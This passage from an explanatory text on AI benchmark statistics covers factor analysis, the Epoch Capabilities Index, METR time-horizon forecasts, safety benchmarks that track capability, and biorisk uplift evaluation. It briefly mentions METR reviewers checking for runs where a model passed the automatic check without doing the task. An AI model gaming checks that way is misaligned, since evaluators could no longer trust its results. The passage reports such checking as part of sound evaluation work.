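A component is a sum of scores, so it picks up some of the noise in each test. *Factor analysis* tries to leave that noise out. Its simplest version treats each score as

score = loading × general factor + unique part,

where the unique parts of different tests are uncorrelated. Two tests then correlate at the product of their loadings. The square of a test's loading is its *common variance*, the part it shares with the other tests. The rest is *unique variance*, which includes random error and also any skill that no other test in the set measures. In the example, every loading is √0.73 = 0.85, so 73% of each test's variance is common and 27% is unique.

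| Twelve tests that all correlate at 0.73 | Share |
|---|---|
| Total variance that the first component explains | 75% |
| Total variance that the general factor explains | 73% |
| Common variance that the general factor explains | 100% |
| Variance in the general factor that the average score explains | 97% |

The 100% is true by construction, because a one-factor analysis assigns all the common variance to that factor. If an analyst extracts three factors, the first factor's share of the common variance falls below 100%, by an amount that depends on the other two. Such a percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows its denominator and the number of factors extracted.

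### Agreement among tests is not validity

When the first factor explains 75% of the variance in test scores, that figure measures how well the tests agree. It doesn't measure how much of the variance in true capability the scores explain, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

The share of variance that the first component explains can be very different from how well the scores predict useful performance. If three benchmarks are copies of one another, the first component explains 100% of the variance in their scores, even if they measure nothing useful. In the earlier invented example, the maintainers' decisions depended equally on whether code works and whether it is easy to maintain, and these two qualities were unrelated across models. With a perfect test of each quality, the first component explains only 50% of the variance in scores, yet the average of the two tests predicts the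 maintainers' decisions perfectly.

If the benchmarks are related to the target only through the general factor, the share that their average explains is a product:

share of target explained = (share of the factor that the average explains) × (share of the target that the factor explains).

For the twelve tests in the table, the first term is 0.97. If the factor correlates with the target at 0.7, the second term is 0.49 and the average explains 0.48 of the variance in the target. Adding a hundred more benchmarks of the same kind would bring the first term closer to 1, but the product could not exceed 0.49. Finding the second term requires measuring the target.

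The general factor also absorbs shared error, such as leaked questions or generous settings that raise a developer's scores on many benchmarks at once.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average is only fair if every model takes the same tests, since a model that has run only the hard ones will look weak. The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fits all of them together so that

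expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Scores from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one show how much the two differ in difficulty, so nobody has to set the difficulties by hand.

The slope determines the range of capabilities over which a benchmark is useful. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models with capabilities of 130, 150 and 160 would score 27%, 73% and 88%. With a slope of 0.3, they would score 5%, 95% and 99.8%. The steeper benchmark separates the first two models much more widely but gives the last two nearly the same score.

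The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get an ECI, and that ECI can shift when Epoch adds other models' results, because Epoch refits everything at once.

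A single score can hide differences between domains. Epoch also calculates separate indices for domains such as mathematics, and a model with a general ECI of 155 can have a mathematics index of 160. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its field. The index also overrates models whose developers optimise for benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models is wider than the difference in their ECIs.

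### How closely benchmarks agree

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 open models on twelve tests. These models remained after near-copies were removed from a list of 3,862 available in March 2024. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the total variance. In people, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

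This doesn't necessarily mean that models have a more unified intelligence than people. The tests given to models were longer and so more reliable, with a median reliability of 0.97, and less noise makes correlations higher. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also quite alike, since nine of the twelve consisted of MMLU questions and none covered spatial ability.

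Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks, using data that include models from as late as 2025, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some pairs had only five models in common, too few for a precise correlation, and benchmarks that cover many years of models tend to correlate more highly. The ECI's correlations with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is also an input to the index.

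Some of the remaining disagreement arises because one model may have trained on far more material resembling a particular test than another has. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) corrected for this across 61 models and 24 benchmarks by giving every model the same extra training on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it. The average Kendall correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. The first component's share of the total variance rose from 70% to 86%, and reached 93% among Qwen models alone.

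Models evidently look much more one-dimensional when they are equally prepared. This result applies to models with up to 14 billion parameters, since larger models were too expensive to retrain. It also describes what models could do after extra training, so the unadjusted figures are more relevant to people who use a model as released, with its uneven preparation.

### Removing the effect of size

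Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so size alone could make benchmarks correlate. If size explains a share s of the variance in each of two tests that correlate at r, then the correlation among models of equal size is

(r − s) / (1 − s).

Kearns made this kind of adjustment for 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in individual tasks. With a typical value of 30%, the formula above gives 0.49, close to the measured 0.48.

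The first of five factors explained 72% of the common variance in the unadjusted scores, and size explained about 47% of the variance in that factor. Kearns concluded that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for size, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Among models of equal size, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.48, which is about as high as the correlation among human mental tests. Kearns also built a statistical model that included size as a cause of capability. No single factor dominated in it, as the two largest explained 41% and 36% of the common variance, but a version without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Both versions used a transformation that stretches scores near the top and bottom of the scale, which seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

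Adjusting for model size also removes some real differences in capability, because larger models are better at many things. The adjusted correlation measures only whether a model that beats another of the same size on one test also tends to beat it on the next.

### Economic benchmarks in July 2026

The leading developers mostly don't publish their models' sizes, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The scores come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis as it stood on 6 July 2026. The company runs every model in the same way. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting), and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

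Four of the twelve are economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. Models do professional tasks in GDPval, work in a command line in Terminal-Bench v2.1, and serve simulated users in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure anything the others don't, and fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data.

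The first component explained 79% of the total variance. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used *parallel analysis*, which generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than nearly all of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random data. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

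Zhu calculated the first factor's share of common variance from a three-factor model, because with one factor the share would have been 100% by construction. The squared loadings of the three factors summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor explains 7.79/10.45 = 74.5% of the common variance and 7.79/12 = 65% of the total variance. The share of common variance also depends heavily on minor choices. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one configuration per model, and to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores.

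Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. After Zhu subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just below Zhu's threshold of 15, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the true share may not have fallen. Zhu also based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, in which adjusting for size lowered the first factor's share from 72% to 41%.

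In another version of the analysis, which used one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Among 58 models with known training compute, it was 16.5 points after adjusting for date and 9.3 after adjusting for both date and compute. The drop can be smaller after the second adjustment, even though that adjustment removes more from the scores, because the share is a ratio and can rise if the other factors shrink faster than the first.

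The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, because parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment for date. In the three-factor version, all four had loadings of at least 0.50 on the same factor, but so did a test of general knowledge (0.69) and a harder version of Terminal-Bench (0.82). Zhu counted the harder Terminal-Bench as scientific coding, although the original plan had classed it as economic.

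### Predicting an economic benchmark from the rest

In a second test, Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven, for configurations left out of the fitting. If the plain average of the eleven predicts as well as several factors do, one dimension is enough.

| Basis for the prediction | Share explained in held-out economic scores |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 0.46 |
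| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.77 |
| Three factors | 0.81 |
| Three factors, release date, size and other details | 0.80 |
| First factor only | 0.11 |

The plain average accounts for most of the result, and three factors add about 4 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). The gain was nearly the same with one configuration per model. It was positive for all four benchmarks, though the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

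In the last row, the leading factor of a three-factor solution predicted far less than a simple average did, which is another reason to be cautious about shares of common variance. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine that factor's direction, which may explain the result.

Whether three factors predict better than the plain average depends on the prediction method. Ridge regression, which gave the best predictions, and a related linear method both did better with three factors. Two methods based on decision trees, which group models by whether their scores pass certain cut-offs, did better with the plain average. Using three factors raised their squared errors by 0.18 and 0.23 times the target's variance, much more than it lowered the error under ridge regression.

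The tree methods probably overfitted. Both made larger errors than ridge regression even with the plain average, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. Each ridge regression fit used about 77 configurations, or 26 per factor, more than the 15 to 20 that Dawes recommended for fitted weights. Still, the finding is less secure because Zhu had not chosen a method in advance.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, because three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 4.8 points. The eleven predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three. A stricter test would set aside all four at once, which Zhu did not try.

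### How the two tests can disagree

Zhu's structural test found one dimension, while the predictive test found more than one. An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose twelve benchmarks form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.8 within a group and 0.7 across groups. The first two eigenvalues are 9.2 and 0.8, close to Zhu's 9.53 and 0.91. With 96 models, parallel analysis would reject the second dimension because 0.8 is well below the threshold of 1.57.

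The plain average of eleven of the twelve tests explains 72% of the variance in the remaining one. A regression on two averages, one for each group, explains 77%. The second dimension is small, but we can use it to identify which tests are most like the one we want to predict.

Parallel analysis requires a dimension to explain more variance than the corresponding dimension in random data, while the predictive test only requires it to reduce errors consistently. Zhu attributes the tests' different results partly to the small sample. But a larger sample would not have changed the result of parallel analysis if the second eigenvalue had stayed at 0.91, because the second eigenvalue in random data is slightly above 1 for any number of models.

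An evaluator who wants a rough ranking can therefore use one index and lose little. Someone choosing a model for a particular kind of work should also look at the benchmarks closest to that work, even if they don't form a separate group in any factor analysis.

### What a translated test adds beyond size

A specific test is worth running if it adds to what evaluators already know about a model. Evaluators often translate MMLU into other languages and use the translations in place of tests written by native speakers. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much such a translation adds.

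They ran 29 open models on seven pairs of tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Each pair had a native test and a machine translation of MMLU in the same language. They first predicted the native score from the model's size and its score on a reading test in that language, then added the translated MMLU score and recorded the rise in R².

| Native test | R² from size and reading | Added by translated MMLU | Partial correlation |
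|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.856 | 0.128 | 0.94 |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.890 | 0.076 | 0.83 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.934 | 0.041 | 0.79 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.954 | 0.024 | 0.73 |
| Estonian exam questions from a second source | 0.818 | 0.059 | 0.57 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.951 | 0.009 | 0.43 |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.23 |

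The *partial correlation* is the correlation between what remains of the two scores after subtracting what size and reading predict. Its square is the incremental share divided by the share that was still unexplained:

(partial correlation)² = added R² / (1 − R² before).

The two measures can rank the tests differently. Translated MMLU adds less for the Estonian school exams (0.024) than for facts about Sweden (0.035). But size and reading left only 0.046 of the variance in the Estonian exams unexplained, and translated MMLU explains more than half of that. They left 0.647 of the variance in facts about Sweden unexplained, and translated MMLU explains only about 5% of that.

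The gains in the first four rows held up when the researchers left out each family of models in turn. The next two were less stable, and the gain for facts about Sweden was not statistically significant. Translation can't add local knowledge that the English questions never covered, but the Swedish facts test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so its format may partly explain the weak result. With 29 models, the sizes of the gains are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the largest gain runs from 0.04 to 0.25.

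The Danish result shows that a simple ranking can mislead. The translated and native tests put about 91% of pairs of models in the same order, but model size and reading score already explained nearly all of the variance. The translated score therefore adds little for someone who knows both. It is still a good guide to the native score if the developer keeps the model's size secret and nobody has run the reading test.

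To check whether the translated test merely repeats the English MMLU, the researchers added each model's English score to the first prediction. The translated test still contributed significantly in six of the seven pairs.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The same question matters even more for safety tests, because a developer could present a general improvement as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated capability scores for 24 base models and 22 chat models from the first principal component of their results on ordinary benchmarks. This component explained 72% of the variance for the base models and 71% for the chat models. The researchers then correlated the capability scores with scores on safety benchmarks. The table gives the correlations for the chat models, where a positive correlation means that more capable models do better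 on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Rank correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Rejects common falsehoods | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| ETHICS | Makes accepted moral judgements | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Seeks less power | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't tell users what they want to hear | −0.73 | 0.53 |
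| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.87 | 0.76 |

A developer who trained a larger model in 2024 could expect better scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS without doing any safety work. Scores in the last row track capability at least as closely, but in the opposite direction, because a model that knows more biology also knows more hazardous biology.

A benchmark that tracks capability can still be worth running. Ren and colleagues point out that people need to know how dangerous capabilities increase as models grow. A low correlation with capability may only mean that a test is noisy. The correlations also depend on how developers train their models. One test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks had a correlation of −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models, so figures from 2024 may not hold for current models.

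### One deep ability or many abilities trained together

The general factor has two main explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent", and they lead to different predictions about new tasks. If the general factor is deep, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves the model at everything. If it is contingent, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, and these abilities rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve them all.

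Benchmark scores look much the same either way. If a developer's budget explained 73% of the variance in each of twelve otherwise unrelated abilities, every pair of abilities would correlate at 0.73, even though improving one would not improve the others. The first component would explain 75% of the variance, as in the example at the start of this section.

Epoch looked for evidence in the variance that the first component leaves unexplained. Its analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half of the variance. The second was only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring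 models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

This fits the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had focused on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch considers this only weak evidence. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also fits that explanation, though such training might improve other skills too.

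The train-before-test results can support either side. Once every model had the same preparation, one dimension explained most of the differences, as the deep explanation would predict. But a small amount of training on each benchmark reordered the models, so benchmark-specific preparation clearly affects the scores people usually see. Adjusting for release date doesn't settle the question either, because models released in the same month can have very different budgets.

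If the deep explanation is right, a model with a high ECI should do well on tasks nobody trained it for, but if the contingent one is right, the index is a good guide only to the skills developers have already tried to improve. Epoch suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill, to see whether its scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

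## A benchmark index standing in for METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is a fairer test of the Epoch Capabilities Index than the index's own component benchmarks, because METR measures horizons on its own tasks and reports them in hours. Measuring a horizon is slow, so analysts have used the index to forecast horizons for new models. METR has since published horizons for some of those models.

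### What METR measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works unsupervised. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

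METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. For each model it then fits a curve,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon. This is the curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times in five, is h × 4^(−1/a). If h is 12 hours and a is 0.7, the 80% horizon is only 1.7 hours.

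METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff measure each new model. They choose a scaffold, fix spurious failures on a set of practice tasks, and then run six attempts at each test task, about a thousand runs in all. They often have to restart runs. Reviewers look for cases where the model passed the automatic check without doing the task. The process takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models. In May 2026 it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

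Long tasks are scarce too. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but there were still only 31 of these. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this task set.

### The forecasts

To estimate a new model's time horizon from its index score, an analyst fits a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon, using models that have both an index score and a published horizon. Each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to its logarithm, so on the fitted line it corresponds to a fixed number of index points. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that number at roughly 5.

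The reported fits look strong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the method behind the index, reported an R² of 0.753 on test data. Epoch's December 2025 regression had an R² of 0.92, according to Aigazine. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reported an R² of 0.977 for 14 reasoning-era models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, reported an R² above 0.99. It used Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks, and the consultant had to extract the scores from a chart.

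| Forecast | Model | Predicted horizon | METR's value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 h | 4.8 h (1.8 to 20.4 h) |
| Independent analyst, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 h | 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |
| Donahue, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | Above 16 h, early version |
| Anthropic's index | Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 h, later 33.8 h | Above 16 h, early version |
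| Anthropic's index, 80% horizon | Claude Mythos Preview | 5.5 h, later 4.6 h | 3.1 h, early version |
| Anthropic's index | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 h, later 15.4 h | None by May 2026 |

The second row includes some judgement, because the analyst distrusted the regression's much higher value for Opus 4.6 and guessed lower. The same analyst guessed 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. In December, Epoch also forecast 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2.

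*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same consultant, provides the later figures for Anthropic's index and predicts a horizon of 20.0 hours for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, apparently for all the models on the chart. The forecasts for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fell by 16% to 18%, although neither model had changed.

The Mythos forecasts are hard to score. METR put the 50% horizon only at "above 16" hours, which is compatible with forecasts of both 16 and 40 hours. The 80% horizon was within the range METR could measure, and the first forecast of it was 1.8 times too high. But METR had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's index score was for the version launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, so the consultant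 doesn't count the result as a failed forecast, though it isn't a successful one either.

### Small errors in logarithms, large errors in hours

Epoch's forecast of Opus 4.5's time horizon was too low by a factor of 1.9. That is 0.9 of a doubling, or about 4.4 index points in the regression. The index itself has errors of that size. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 5 points per doubling, the top of that interval implies a horizon 2.6 times as long as the bottom.

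Suppose the horizons in a regression have a standard deviation of 2 doublings. With an R² of 0.92, the errors have a standard deviation of 2 × √0.08 = 0.57 doublings, so 95% of horizons fall within a factor of about 2.2 of the line. For a forecast of 12 hours, that range is 5.6 to 26 hours. With an R² of 0.99, it is 9 to 16 hours.

METR's own intervals are wider than that. METR (2026) stressed that readers should take its range for Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over twenty, at face value. The range for Opus 4.6 is even wider, which Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* to the shortage of very long tasks, the guessed human completion times for many of them, and how close the model is to solving the whole set.

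A line can fit such uncertain values with an R² above 0.99 because the models share some of their error. METR finds its intervals by resampling the tasks, and all the models attempt the same tasks. If the long tasks are unusually hard, the horizons of all the strong models come out too low together, and the line shifts or tilts to match. Older models also have narrower intervals. If each horizon instead had an independent error as large as the one for Opus 4.6 (about 0.9 doublings), even a perfect index would explain only about 0.8 of the variance in the example above.

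The human times can cause the same kind of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds the same constant to every logarithm and does not change R², so a good fit is very little evidence that the hours are right.

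### Two quantities that rise with time

Newer models tend to have both higher index scores and longer horizons. Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate, even if nothing else connects them. If release date explains a share s₁ of the variance in one and s₂ of the variance in the other, and what remains is unrelated, then

r = √(s₁ × s₂).

An index can correlate strongly with time horizon even if it adds no information about a model's horizon beyond what its release date provides. Suppose horizons double every seven months and individual models deviate from that trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. Suppose an index follows its own trend just as closely, with unrelated deviations. For models released evenly over three years, r is 0.96 and R² is 0.92, the same as Epoch's. R² is 0.98 over six years, 0.53 over one year, and zero among models released on the same day.

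Adjusting both quantities for release date, as Zhu did within a set of benchmarks, would show how much of the correlation remains. A simpler check is whether the index forecasts time horizons better than release date alone. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours and doubling every seven months gives 6.2 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with the analyst's 8.7 and METR's 12. The index-based guess was closer to METR's figure, but all three values are inside METR's interval. For Mythos Preview, extending the trend two months from METR's 12 hours gives about 15 hours, nearly the same as Donahue's 16.

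One potential advantage of an index is that it can pick up a sudden jump. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast, based mainly on the trend, was that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours. By early March, that already looked much too conservative to Cotra because of Opus 4.6. Benchmark scores published with a model could have given some warning.

### How one model changed the order of two others

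Release dates can't distinguish between two models released at the same time, so such pairs test whether an index adds any information beyond the date. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex almost immediately after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the analyst in the second row of the table tried to forecast the time horizons of both.

The analyst added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data, refitted the index on ten benchmarks, and regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on it for eight models, weighting stronger models more heavily. GPT-5.3-Codex had three usable scores and Opus 4.6 had four. They shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. But Opus also scored extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with the highest fitted difficulty of any benchmark, and its forecast was far above Codex's.

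Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. When the analyst added them, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro rose. Codex had been tested on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and Opus had not. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had an exceptional ARC-AGI-2 score, ranked first with an estimated time horizon of 11 hours.

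Neither Codex nor Opus had new scores. But adding a model means refitting the whole index, and few models had scores on the new benchmarks, so adding one could change how an old score counted toward the index. Developers also choose which results to publish, and the analyst suspected that both companies had picked favorable ones. This would raise a forecast based on three or four scores much more than one based on twenty.

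### Range restriction

People usually consult a forecast to compare a few of the best models, which differ much less from one another than the full set of models in the regression. A correlation tends to be weaker among similar models than across a more varied set, an effect called *range restriction*.

Suppose the index explains a share r² of the variance across all models. Among a narrower group, the standard deviation of index scores is u times as large. If the line stays the same, the variance it explains shrinks by a factor of u². The errors around the line don't shrink at all. The share in the narrower group is therefore

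r²u² / (r²u² + 1 − r²),

and its square root is the new correlation. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the share is 0.073/(0.073 + 0.19) = 0.28, down from 0.81, and the correlation is 0.53.

| Share explained across all models | Half the spread | 0.3 of the spread | 0.1 of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

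If an R² of 0.99 were real, it would stay high even among models with a much narrower spread, but an R² of 0.92 would leave about half the variance unexplained among models with 0.3 times the spread.

The formula assumes that the same straight line holds in the narrower group, that the errors are equally large there, and that the group was selected by index score. Equally large errors are doubtful for the best models, because they have fewer benchmark scores, more of their scores are near the ceiling, and METR has fewer tasks long enough to test them. Larger errors would push the share below the figures in the table. If the models were selected by horizon instead, the formula would need the spread of horizons rather than the spread of index scores.

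### Forecasting beyond the best model

A new leading model is off the end of the line, where mistakes in the slope matter most. If the errors around a fitted line have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of a forecast at index score x is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where n is the number of models and x̄ is their average score. Take eight models with evenly spaced scores and a new one two steps above the best. The square root is then 1.36, compared with 1.06 for a model in the middle. If s is a quarter of a doubling (an error of about 19%), a forecast of 16 hours has a 95% interval from 9 to 28 hours.

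That interval still assumes that the line stays straight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line fitted to models whose horizons span the 2-to-30-minute range could be too steep for models with longer horizons, and its forecasts would then be too high.

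Checking such forecasts requires longer tasks than METR has. Its longest takes people 30 hours, so METR couldn't have confirmed a 40-hour horizon for Mythos Preview even if the forecast was right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still described the capabilities METR tests as getting harder to measure.

### When the index and the horizon share a flaw

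Epoch found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch treats the two results as consistent, but both may be artefacts of a change, at about that time, in the kind of tests used to measure the best models. METR's set combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the best models were moving from the first group to the second. Epoch was adding many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning to its index just as developers began training models to reason. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the older ones, steady progress would look like an acceleration on both measures.

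The horizon is also more like a benchmark score than its units suggest. Its logarithm rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks that a model solves, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 6 percentage points. The regression is in effect predicting one more software benchmark from an average of others, so shared error can raise R² here too.

Some of the forecasts were published before METR measured the horizons they predicted, which counts in their favor. An analyst who already knows the horizons can try different benchmarks, weights and sets of models until the line fits, and R² will rise whether or not the line has any predictive value. A forecast published in advance can't be adjusted to fit the result. If it proves accurate for a new model, it therefore provides evidence that no R² on the old models can, and that evidence is stronger if a forecast based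 on the date alone would have been different. There are only a few such forecasts so far, and the clearest comparisons show errors of factors of 1.4 and 1.9.

Even a long run of successes would not rule out the artefact, though, because each new model takes the same kinds of test for the index as for METR's time horizon. Ruling it out requires evidence from outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their models' performance on internal work. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's extrapolation for the best models on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, compared with roughly 12 minutes in OpenAI's data.

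A gap in this direction is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them. METR warns that models do worse on messier work and that horizons vary enormously between fields. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Dividing the index by 33 doesn't reliably correct for the gap, because the ratio isn't constant. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend, so a correction worked out in June would have been too small by October.

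## Biology question sets standing in for help in a real laboratory

For biological risk, the main question is how much a model helps a person, whereas the earlier cases concerned what a model does by itself. Researchers call this help *uplift* and define it as the difference in success between people who have an AI model and similar people who have only the internet. Developers mostly judge uplift by how well their models answer biology questions.

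In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, even on questions in each virologist's own specialty. But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

### Three kinds of evidence and what they cost

The cheapest evidence comes from giving a question set to the model alone. A more expensive test has people answer the questions with or without a model, so the results also depend on the user's skill, but it still involves no laboratory work. The most expensive evidence comes from a laboratory trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without a model.

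*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks question sets and other computer-based tests as stronger evidence than arguments from first principles but weaker than laboratory trials. Only actual incidents would be stronger evidence than trials. SecureBio compares the computer-based tests to test-tube studies of a new drug, which are more informative than theory but less informative than a clinical trial.

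A question set isn't always cheaper to create than a trial. A researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial so far wrote for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, another leading biology question set, cost $2.9 million. Question sets save money through reuse, since a developer can run an existing one on each new model for a fraction of the original cost, while a trial needs new participants every time. That saving shrinks if models beat the experts within months and no one can take reassurance from the results anymore.

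The difference in time is larger. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

### What a question set can rule out

SecureBio argues that a low score can help rule out a danger. If a model lacks some knowledge even with good prompts and tools, it can't pass it on to a user. A high score doesn't show that a user will succeed, because the user also has to ask the right questions, recognise bad answers and do the work by hand. Uplift would then be low wherever scores are low, but could be any amount where they are high. A single correlation describes this pattern badly, because low scores predict uplift much more accurately than high ones.

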